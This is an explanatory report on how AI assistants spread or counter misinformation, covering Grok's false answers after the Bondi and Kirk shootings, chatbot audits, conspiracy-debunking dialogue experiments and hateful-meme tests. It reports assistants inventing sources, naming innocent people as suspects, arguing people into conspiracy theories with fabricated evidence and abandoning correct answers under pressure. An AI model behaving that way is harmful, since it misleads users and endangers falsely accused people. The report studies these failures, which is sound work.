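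Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025) and Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes* give the times of the main events.

| Sydney time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6.45 pm | Al-Ahmed disarms the gunman |
| About 7.45 pm | Footage is circulating on X |
| 9.46 pm | A user posts the fake article on X |
| About 11 pm | The television network 7News has named al-Ahmed, and experts have called the site a fake |
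| 12.20 am | An analyst, Nathan Ruser, describes the hoax on X |
| 12.25 am | Grok first names Crabtree as the hero |
| Over the next few hours | Grok repeats the claim, then offers both names, then calls the Crabtree story fake |
| 4 am | Grok is still occasionally naming Crabtree |

The correct name had therefore been public for more than an hour when Grok first got it wrong. Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* describes how the error seems to have begun. One user asked Grok for the hero's real name and got the right answer. A second user then gave Grok the contents of the fake article, and Grok changed its answer to Crabtree and said he was in line for a medal.

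Many of the people who asked about Edward Crabtree already believed the rumour about him. One user replied to a viral post about al-Ahmed by claiming that the hero was really an IT professional called Crabtree, then asked Grok who Crabtree was. The user asked this to spread the rumour with Grok's support, though it looked like a request for an explanation.

Grok's answers probably added little to the rumour's reach. The Journal's *Conspiracies, false identities, and AI feature in misinformation shared after Sydney shooting* found one post naming Crabtree with more than 122.5 million views. If Grok had repeated the claim in 1,000 replies, each with the 44 impressions typical of its answers, the total would have been 44,000, or less than 0.04% of that post's views. Startup Daily's writer also doubts that Grok's false answers spread widely. They may have mattered more as something people could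 cite in arguments, but nobody has measured whether they changed any reader's mind.

Grok also wrongly told users that the real footage was an old video of a man climbing a palm tree. AAP's *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack* reports that X users attached a note calling that answer misleading, which they could not have done if Grok had given it in a private chat.

### Data voids

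Michael Golebiewski, who works on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" in 2018 for a search query that returns few or no results. Golebiewski and boyd explain in *Data Voids* that most voids are harmless until something makes many people search for the same words at once. Whoever has published pages containing those words then supplies most of what the searchers find.

Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) describes five kinds of data void, two of which fit the Bondi case. In the first, breaking news creates a void that reporters will fill within hours, and manipulators try to fill it before them. In the second, manipulators invent a new term, publish pages about it and then push it into public discussion. The other three kinds involve outdated terms, related ideas that manipulators have split into separate vocabularies, and disturbing queries that have always returned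 bad results.

After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, people coordinating on online forums filled Twitter and Reddit with posts blaming left-wing groups. They knew that search engines promote posts from those sites when there is nothing better to show. They also used fake accounts to send journalists misleading questions. *Newsweek* repeated the accusation in a headline that attributed it to far-right media only at the end, and many sites cut off the attribution.

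"Edward Crabtree" was a new term of this kind. By midnight, a search for the man who disarmed the gunman could find 7News, but a search for Crabtree would mostly have found the fake article and posts about it. Using the invented name in a question therefore steers an assistant towards the hoax. A search engine shows the unfamiliar web address next to the claim, whereas Grok turned the article into a short biography without naming its source.

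Golebiewski and boyd think data voids around breaking news and invented terms are especially hard to fix, because a search engine cannot show good pages that nobody has written yet. An assistant can tell the user that the only page it can find is a few hours old, which a search engine in 2019 could not do.

### Counting one source twice

An assistant's answer can make weak evidence look strong, as the 70% hints from the cascade example show. A reader who has no idea whether Crabtree is real might treat a post about him as one such hint and become 70% confident that he is. If Grok confirms the post and the reader counts this as a second, independent hint, confidence rises to 84%. It should have stayed at 70%, because Grok was repeating the article behind the post. A reader on X often cannot tell that Grok was copying, whereas Dev in the cascade model knows that Cleo was copying and so learns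 nothing from her choice.

An assistant can make the evidence for a rumour look even stronger by inventing sources. After a gunman killed the American conservative activist Charlie Kirk on 10 September 2025, a false rumour spread that the killer was Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker who had been in Toronto at the time. According to PolitiFact, the rumour may have started with an X account impersonating a local Fox station, and a post that credited Fox News had more than 992,000 views. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) quotes Grok telling users that CNN, the *New York Times* and Fox News had all verified the story, though none of them had reported it. A reader who treated the post and the three outlets as four independent hints, each enough to make them 70% sure on its own, would be 97% sure that Mallinson was the killer.

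CBS News found ten Grok posts that named a wrong suspect, and a dozen from the day after Kirk's death that said he was alive. Grok eventually posted that it had named the wrong man, but by then posts with the man's name and face were circulating. Late on Thursday, the day after the shooting, Google's AI summary wrongly identified the last person to ask Kirk a question as the man the FBI was looking for. The claim was gone by Friday morning. Pro-Kremlin sources cited another Google summary as proof that Kirk had been on a Ukrainian blacklist, but NewsGuard found no evidence that he had.

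News coverage does not help if it repeats the rumour. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, X users claimed that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying military aid to Iran. The *Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au both carried the story. Six days after it appeared, Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. Perplexity's account on X cited "multiple credible reports". Talbot and Olson checked the flight numbers against the tracking company's records, and the company confirmed to them that no such plane had entered Iranian airspace.

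### What NewsGuard's audits measure

Talbot and Olson work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims from the company's catalogue and put each one to every chatbot in three ways. An innocent prompt is a neutral question about the claim, a leading prompt is worded as if the claim were true, and a malign prompt is meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round its safeguards. An answer that repeats the claim counts as misinformation even if it includes a caveat.

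NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The table also includes figures from Talbot and Olson, July figures from NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and figures from its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
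| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | More than 28% | Not given | Not given |

NewsGuard attributes the rise to web search. Chatbots that had once declined to discuss recent events now looked them up, and often drew on unreliable pages. But the debunking rate also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among prompts the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the headline figure shows.

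The comparison also depends heavily on the month. The rate was 20% in July 2025 and 35% in August, and chatbots are unlikely to have become that much worse in a few weeks. Each audit tests only ten claims, so two or three difficult ones can change the average a lot. Scores for individual chatbots are even less precise. The Decoder reports that Claude did best in August 2025 with 10% and Gemini came next with 16.67%, a difference of two answers out of 30.

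Two-thirds of the prompts push the chatbot towards the falsehood, so the averages probably overstate the risk to someone who asks a neutral question. The malign prompts are more like requests to make a new version of a rumour than requests to explain one. The test also includes only false claims, so a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score.

A newer test, described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), left out the malign prompts. The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to select 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. In July 2026 they asked the six most commonly used chatbots in the United States a neutral and a leading question about each story. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

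NPR also entered the questions into four search engines, and counted a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots left the stories unchallenged less often than the search results did, while the AI summaries above the results did so more often. A user who gives up on a chatbot and searches instead may be worse off. Some of the stories were months old and NewsGuard had already fact-checked all of them, so the test is weak evidence of what happens in the first few hours. The researcher Morgan Wack told NPR that AI tools make more errors when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful.

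### Questions from real users and broadcasters

The most detailed study of an assistant during breaking news used questions that people had asked it, rather than prompts written for the research. For the study, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) collected Grok's posts on X from 12 to 15 June 2025, at the start of the Israel-Iran war. Nearly 130,000 of these posts concerned the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

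An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, had more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 answers. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the answers confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute, and in other answers it placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. If each answer had an independent 31% chance of confirming the video, someone who asked three times would have had a 67% chance of getting at least one confirmation to screenshot.

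Grok began citing the note within about a minute of the note's earliest known appearance and used it 67 times to call the video fake, though some answers were still wrong. For another fake video, of collapsing buildings, Grok found accurate news reports of Iranian strikes on Israel and treated them as evidence that the footage was genuine.

Public broadcasters ran a much broader test that summer (EBU, 2025). Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity ordinary news questions, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" (an example from DW), and graded more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but many of these problems concerned sources. Major accuracy problems, which are more relevant to rumours, appeared in 20%. That is still high for questions that contained no false claim, although the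 graders work for organisations that compete with assistants for readers.

### Declining, or answering with uncertainty

In NewsGuard's tests, the share of prompts that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025. The share of responses that debunked the false claim rose by 14 percentage points, and the share that repeated it rose by 17. If the end of refusals caused the whole change, it was an improvement only if a debunk does at least 1.2 times as much good as a repeated falsehood does harm. This comparison is rough because the claims and the models also changed.

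The case for declining to answer is strongest when a rumour accuses someone. If an assistant names Mallinson before the police name a suspect, an innocent man may face threats, whereas waiting delays a curious user's answer by a few hours. A refusal also gives people spreading the rumour no verdict to quote.

Refusing every question about recent news would also cause harm. Someone near a shooting may need to know which streets to avoid, and about half the posts that users ask Grok to check appear to be true. A BBC/EBU toolkit published with the broadcasters' study lists both refusing to answer legitimate news questions and an over-confident tone as failings.

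An assistant can answer a question about a rumour and say how uncertain the answer is. During the Israel-Iran war, a post seen over four million times claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies about the post, and Grok consistently said that it could not verify the claim. People who believe a rumour cannot cite such an answer as proof, and the assistant does not have to retract it if the facts turn out differently.

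An assistant has to state uncertainty at the start of its answer. When NPR asked Meta AI about a false story that Ukrainian soldiers were staying illegally in France, it presented the story as a French magazine's reporting and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph. Many readers will have stopped reading by then, and a screenshot can leave the caveat out.

A confident denial is not a safe default either. In January 2026, hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT told a journalist from *Wired* that the capture had not happened. Perplexity suggested that such reports came from misinformation. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google answered correctly. In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center report that ChatGPT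 gave the right answer two days later, after searching the web. They conclude that it probably had not searched the first time, and warn that such denials may persuade people that accurate news is a trick.

At 10 pm in Sydney, before 7News had named anyone, a good answer would have been that nobody had confirmed the hero's identity and that the only article giving a name was on a brand-new site. At 12.25 am, a good answer would have named al-Ahmed, credited 7News, and explained that the Crabtree story came from a site registered that day.

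Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer if the user asks them to look at the evidence and sources again. An assistant could make that second check itself, with an extra search or two, before replying. People typically ask Grok about a post hours after it appeared, so a slightly slower answer would make little difference to them.

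## Conversations that argue people out of conspiracy theories, or into them

An assistant has much more material for answering an old conspiracy theory than for answering a rumour that is an hour old. Investigators and journalists have spent years answering the claim that the US government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, and much of what they wrote is in the models' training data. But many psychologists have argued that facts make little difference to believers, because people hold such theories to meet a need, such as for certainty or control.

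### The 2024 experiment

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested that view by having GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, argue with believers. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and gave their evidence for it. The model condensed the theory into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept participants only if what they described was actually a conspiracy theory and they rated it 50 or above.

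They then randomly assigned 60% of these believers to discuss the theory with the model for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. The researchers gave the model each person's reasons and rating, and instructed it to persuade the person that the theory was unsupported. The remaining 40%, the control group, talked to the same model about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI and rated their theory again afterwards.

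Rand described one conversation to Hendrix (2024), in *Using AI to Engage People about Conspiracy Beliefs*. A participant who was certain that 9/11 was an inside job argued that jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel. The model agreed that the fuel burns at about 1,000°C and steel melts at about 1,500°C, but added that steel loses half its strength by 650°C. After more similar exchanges, the participant's belief fell from 100 to 40.

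Most people's beliefs changed less. In the first study, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second, 12.3 points more, roughly a fifth of the starting level in both cases. In the first study, 27% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group, so nearly three-quarters of the people who had argued with the model still leaned towards their theory or were undecided.

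When the researchers recontacted the first group after ten days and again after two months, participants' belief in their conspiracy theory had not significantly recovered. Even if everyone who failed to reply had gone back to their original rating, the effect would have been 12.7 points. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

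A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from sample conversations as true and one as misleading. Even so, the conversations would not improve discernment if they made people doubt everything. Belief did not fall significantly among participants who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments. These participants made up only 1.2% of the sample, or about 26 people, so this is weak reassurance.

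In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the work, attached a warning to it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 the researchers corrected their archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 and left the effect at about 20%. The detailed figures above are from the original version, but the researchers report that the corrected ones match them in direction, significance and approximate size. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots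 help debunk conspiracy theories*).

### What makes it work

The model might have succeeded because people saw it as neutral, because it was polite and patient, because it wrote at great length, or because its evidence was good. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these possible causes by removing them one at a time in two further experiments with 2,193 American believers.

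Researchers told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate. In other versions, they halved the length of the model's replies, told it to inform people without trying to persuade them, or replaced the dialogue with a single message tailored to the participant's reasons. The effect on participants' beliefs persisted after each of these changes. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, even though the model still told participants that the theory was false.

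The effect may have shrunk in some of the altered versions it "survived". Most of these versions had about 130 participants each, and the researchers had planned for groups large enough to detect a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter.

The single-message result is the most relevant to public assistants, which often reply only once. It suggests that a reply on X could have much of the effect of a conversation if it addressed the reader's own reasons for believing the claim. But a public reply can be tailored only to what the asker wrote, and other readers may believe the claim for different reasons.

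ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment by Boissin and colleagues (2025) in which nearly 1,000 people talked to a model. Their confidence in conspiracy theories and other inaccurate beliefs fell whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human. A well-informed person could presumably persuade believers too, but few people know enough to answer whatever a believer brings up about steel, vaccines and voting machines.

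The method also works on beliefs closely tied to prejudice or party. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, report that it reduced belief in theories that have been part of anti-Jewish prejudice for centuries. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Conversations that answered their specific claims reduced their confidence more than either an unrelated chat or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Also tailoring the arguments to participants' values made no significant difference.

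### Theories that are only days old

If the method works by presenting evidence, it should be weaker when little evidence exists. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried it on people who suspected a conspiracy behind a recent event. They tested 472 people within 11 days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 people about a week after Charlie Kirk's murder.

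The conversations lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, which is roughly half the effect seen with older theories. They also lowered it by about 6 points more than a fixed list of the known facts did, so answering people's own suspicions helped.

Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on facts and argument than it had with older theories. It more often advised people to wait for evidence, asked what would change their minds and pointed them to credible sources. This is compatible with the result of *Just the Facts*, because telling someone that no evidence of a plot has appeared is still an argument about evidence.

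It is unclear whether arguing with the model makes people more careful next time. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a gunman hiding on his property. People who had argued with the model about the first attempt had about half the odds of other participants of thinking the truth about the second would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked participants about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. Those who had argued with the model were no less suspicious about the shooting than the rest, but they scored about 3 points lower on a scale of general conspiracy beliefs.

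Neither experiment covers the first hours after an event. The first participants talked to the model three days afterward, when reporters had already corrected many of the early errors that an assistant might have repeated.

### The same method in reverse

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can also argue people into conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. Except where noted in the table, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. Another AI model with web access then checked the claims.

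| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
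| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

On average, most models were about as good at spreading a false belief as at correcting one. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference because the standard version already argued for the theory in 97% of conversations when told to. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the standard model supplied invented evidence.

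Arguments against a theory did produce large changes of mind more often. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor.

Persuasion works so similarly in both directions because the method is the same. The model answers a person's particular doubts with many specific claims, and nobody can check a dozen claims in the middle of a conversation. A true statement about the strength of hot steel and an invented one about a laboratory report look equally credible. Even true claims can strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory. Claude's claims were false less than half as often as Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief by at least as much. A model could accurately describe the CIA's secret experiments of the 1950s and leave someone more inclined to believe in a secret experiment today.

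How a model uses this ability depends on its instructions and training. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about three-fifths less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but left it almost as effective at debunking them. When asked to promote a theory, it failed to make the case in 15% of conversations, often because it set out the facts and then argued against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the rest, its effect on belief was 64% of what it had been without the instruction. By these figures, the failures to argue for the theory account for slightly more than half of its reduced effectiveness, and weaker arguments account for the rest.

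When the researchers instructed GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Its training evidently protected users from a bad instruction, while the training of the other three models did not. Retraining can remove such protection, as it did for the version of GPT-4o used in the first experiment, which researchers had retrained to comply with almost any request.

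The damage was also reversible. In a second conversation after the first experiment, participants learned that the AI had misled them and were given rebuttals of its false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, ending almost 6 points below where it had begun. But this correction came within minutes, from someone who knew exactly which claims were false, and people misled by a chatbot at home will rarely get one.

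### When nobody tells the model what to argue

People who open an assistant at home usually talk to a model that hasn't been told to debunk or promote anything. Its first answer is often good. Chatbots corrected about three-quarters of the foreign falsehoods in NPR's test, and GPT-4 changed people's minds even when it was told only to inform them. Problems arise when the user disagrees with the first answer.

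Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) describes an experiment that UNESCO and University College London presented in November. Researchers got correct answers about climate from 15 models, then disagreed with them and kept pressing. Every model eventually accepted some of the user's incorrect views. The models did not necessarily give up every correct answer, and ordinary users may not press as hard, but a believer who has spent years collecting evidence is likely to. In the debunking experiments, participants could object as much as they liked, but researchers had instructed the model to keep arguing.

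Sycophancy of this kind is hard to remove partly because people like it. In the first experiment of Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants found the model that promoted their theory more collaborative than the one that challenged it. They rated its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the other model's, and their trust in AI rose more. A company that trained its assistant to earn high ratings from users like these would be rewarding agreement with their suspicions.

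In a study by Liao and Sundar, people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was badly wrong (reported in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Giving users a way to verify the answers made them more sceptical.

Some users also resist good answers. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. How credible they found the claims and answers depended mainly on the participants themselves. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus gave higher ratings, so the people with most to learn from ChatGPT were the least inclined to believe it. Wang measured credibility rather than changes of mind, though, and people who doubt an AI can still be persuaded by it. In the 2024 experiment, people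 with very little trust in AI changed their beliefs less than others, but the typical estimate for them was still a fall of nearly 10 points.

### Who would talk to a debunking bot

Participants in these experiments were paid to take a survey, and the researchers chose which conversation each person had. Outside a study, believers would have to be willing to have the argument. Costello, Pennycook and Rand think it unlikely that many entrenched believers would be, but they did not test this by giving participants the choice.

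Like corrections to a viral clip, these conversations have little overall effect if they reach few people. If one believer in a hundred used such a bot and it lowered their belief by 16.8 points, average belief among all believers would fall by less than 0.2 points. Even that may overstate the effect, because many volunteers would probably already have doubts, and some of them would have changed their minds anyway.

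The researchers suggest taking the arguments to believers instead. A search engine could show a tailored answer to anyone who looks up a conspiracy theory, or an AI account could reply to people who post about one. Either would reach people who never asked for a debate, but an account that argues with strangers may not get the eight minutes of attention that a paid participant gives.

### Whether the change reaches other people

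All of this concerns what one person believes after a private conversation. The trend as a whole weakens only if that person also shares less or influences someone else.

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, used a more social setting. Their experiment was preregistered (they published their hypotheses in advance) and put 1,265 people in live groups of 10 to 28 around the 2024 US election. In each of three rounds, participants rated a true or false political statement on a five-point scale, saw three responses to it and could change their rating. In the control condition, all three responses came from other participants. For everyone else, one of the three came from a model that was given the statement's accuracy and adapted its argument to the reader's likely news sources and style.

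Ratings moved towards the truth by 0.35 points with the model's message and by 0.10 without it. The message was only one of several responses, and only about half of the people who saw it said afterwards that they had interacted with a bot. The result supports the finding that a short tailored message can work without a dialogue.

At the end of each round, participants saw six responses and chose three people to follow. Of those who had the model in their group, 70% followed it at least once, and 54% of these followed it in all three rounds. These figures imply that participants followed the model in between 49% and 60% of rounds. Choosing at random would have led them to follow it in 50%, so the model was at best moderately more popular than chance would predict. The 30% who never followed it may include the people it was most important to reach.

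Proma and colleagues also found that participants with the model followed more accurate people. On a scale from 0 (fully accurate) to 4 (fully wrong), the people they followed averaged 1.55, compared with 2.02 in the control condition. Part of this gap probably comes from the calculation, which left out the most accurate account each person followed to avoid counting the model itself. If someone in the control condition follows three people who score 1, 2 and 3, dropping the best leaves an average of 2.5. If someone else follows the model and two people who score 1 and 3, only the model is dropped, which leaves an average of 2. The human accounts are equally accurate in both cases, but the results differ by half a point. This distortion arises only for participants who followed the model, since the others also lost their best human account, but the true effect on whom people follow may still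 be much smaller than it looks.

The experiment did not measure sharing, and participants had nothing to repost. A real change in whom people follow could still eventually affect what spreads, because it affects what they see next.

The best evidence on sharing is the fourth experiment of Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, which used Claude, Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.2. Before and after the conversation, 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to publish it. When the model had argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.

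Arguments for the theory had much less effect on sharing. Claude and Grok each raised the proportion of participants willing to publish a supporting post by about 9 points, just short of statistical significance, and Gemini made no clear difference. Yet all three had raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The researchers think people hesitate to publish something that might turn out to be false because it could damage their reputation. Even participants whose beliefs had not moved in the model's direction showed the same imbalance in what they would share.

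Changes in belief and in sharing were only loosely related (correlations of 0.34 to 0.41), so measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other. A person can come to believe a theory without posting about it, or stop posting about it while still believing it.

The fall in supporting posts is also nearly equal to the rise in opposing ones, so about as many people would still post about the theory, but more of them would argue against it. That is an improvement if the theory is already widely known, but if it is obscure, the new posts could introduce it to people who had never heard of it, as the warnings about Momo did.

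Nobody published any of these posts, and participants had just spent nearly ten minutes thinking about whether the theory was true. People scrolling through a feed are in a different frame of mind. Rand told Hendrix that survey participants distinguish true headlines from false ones well when asked about accuracy, but hardly at all when asked which they would share. He thinks this is because people forget to consider accuracy among the baby pictures and jokes. A changed belief may therefore affect what someone reposts a month later less than it affected their choices in the experiment.

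Rand and his colleagues showed 33 million Facebook users and 75,000 Twitter users advertisements reminding them to think about accuracy, and found that the ads significantly reduced the misinformation people actually shared. Researchers could test whether debunking conversations do the same by offering a random half of consenting users a conversation about a theory they had posted, then counting the misinformation everyone posted over the following weeks.

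## Hateful memes: explaining them and making new ones

When someone who thinks the US government planned the 9/11 attacks makes claims about steel and jet fuel, an assistant can answer with evidence. A hateful meme often contains no claim to answer, only a joke that some people understand and others don't.

### How a coded meme works

White supremacists share drawings of a bowl haircut to praise the man who murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. Insiders recognize the haircut as his, but most people see only a silly hairstyle. If anyone objects, the person who posted the drawing can say that it is only a haircut and that the critic can't take a joke.

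A milder, invented meme could work the same way. A smiling cartoon cat counts teaspoons above the caption "Such a lovely visit!" Users of one forum post it under news stories about immigrants from Ruritania, a fictional country, to suggest that Ruritanians steal. Neither the cat nor the caption is hateful alone. *Beyond Hate* (2026) explains that the harm in memes often comes from the combination of image and text. Here the harm also depends on where the meme is posted, which an assistant cannot know if a user uploads only the picture.

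The code in a hateful meme protects the people who use it only while outsiders can't read it. A parent who learns what the meme means can talk to the child who shared it, and a moderator can tell which copies to remove. Explaining the meme carries a small risk, because a teenager who had missed the insult will now understand it.

Requests for new versions of a coded hateful meme are also hard to police, because the request itself may contain nothing hateful. If a forum uses a cat counting teaspoons as a hateful symbol, an image generator that refused the prompt "Draw a cat counting teaspoons" would mostly block people with no hateful intent, and the forum could switch to another animal, such as a magpie.

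### How well models read the code

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *From Meme to Threat*, showed 39 hateful memes to seven AI models that anyone can download. Three of the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 5 for detail and accuracy. When the question did not name the meme, the models' average scores ranged from 3.1 to 3.9 for detail and from 3.7 to 4.1 for accuracy.

For most of the models, naming the meme made a large difference only with the haircut. The table gives the accuracy scores of LLaVA 13B, one of the better models.

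| Meme | Picture only | Picture and name |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature | 4.19 | 4.17 |
| Trollface, racist versions | 4.50 | 4.60 |
| Pepe the Frog, racist versions | 4.17 | 4.21 |
| Bowl haircut | 3.20 | 4.29 |
| Moon Man, a racist cartoon character | 3.93 | 3.85 |

One model described the haircut as a shield with a white onion when it was shown only the picture. It gave a much better answer when it was also given the name. The background was evidently in its training data, but the model didn't use it without the name, so it would be little help to a parent who has only the picture.

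The scores probably overstate how well the models would do with a parent who just types "What is this?" Twenty of the 25 questions about each set of memes were specific, and some gave the answer away, for instance by asking which community the picture stereotyped.

Some of the worst errors were about tone. One answer described the Happy Merchant as a playful way of making light of stereotypes, and models sometimes described racist Pepe memes as satire. Such explanations repeat the poster's own excuse. The three graders may have underestimated how serious these errors were because, as they acknowledge, none of them belongs to a group that the memes attack.

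These models date from 2023, but researchers still find similar faults. *Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026) describes models that miss coded hate, react to keywords regardless of context, or reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. A model that flags the teaspoon cat because the thread contains the word "immigrants" is right by luck, and will also flag a news report that uses the word.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested how well six leading commercial AI models recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist ideas. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers more than 25,000 chats held between August and October 2025, some of them about images. Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21, according to Particle.news' *ADL Index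 Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism*. Grok had posted antisemitic remarks on X in July 2025. Llama had come last of four models in an earlier ADL test, in March 2025, which put 8,600 questions to each, according to Jewish News' *Leading AI tools show antisemitic and anti-Israel bias, ADL finds*.

The models handled old claims, such as Jewish control of the media, better than they handled extremist material, as one would expect if they rely on refutations that people have already written. The ranking also depends on ADL's definitions. One of its three categories covers bias against Zionism, so a model will probably lose points if it treats a statement as political opinion when ADL considers it prejudice.

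### What models produce on request

Ma and colleagues also gave each meme to four of their models and asked, in plain words, for hate speech, a joke or a slogan based on it. The models refused 5% to 28% of the requests for hate speech, depending on the model, and none of the requests for jokes or slogans. Software that scores the toxicity of text flagged about 40% of the hate speech and about 10% of the jokes and slogans.

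The 40% figure seems to describe the smaller models, because Ma and colleagues also report that the two larger models produced almost no hate speech above the toxicity threshold. The larger models often pointed out the harm instead, and the refusal count included these answers only if they opened with a standard apology.

The 10% figure is more likely to be too low than too high. The software scored only the words, so it would rate "Such a lovely visit!" as polite even though the caption conveys the insult when it appears under the cat. The same gap can affect moderation. OpenAI tells developers that its moderation model checks for hate and harassment only in text, so a website that relied on the model to screen uploaded memes would not find out whether a picture was hateful.

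Video generators did worse than the larger models in that experiment. ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* tested four tools with the same 50 prompts between August and October 2025. Every prompt contained a term, symbol or person associated with extremists.

| Tool | Company | Prompts refused, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | OpenAI | 30 |
| Veo 3 | Google | 10 |
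| Character-3 | Hedra | 2 |
| Sora 1 | OpenAI | 0 |

ADL's headline was that the tools produced videos "at least 40% of the time", which is the rate for the tool that accepted the fewest requests. Together, the tools accepted 158 of the 200 requests, or 79%. All three companies had rules against hateful or violent content, so the differences lie in how well they enforced those rules.

In the examples ADL published, Sora 2 mostly refused prompts for openly grotesque or violent scenes, such as a Jewish man with fangs drinking blood, but accepted several that looked innocent. All four tools animated a child in a shirt reading "I love 764!", a reference to an online network that glorifies violence and exploits children. Sora 2 also had the child call 764 a lucky number, which nobody had requested, so it had apparently treated the code as an ordinary number.

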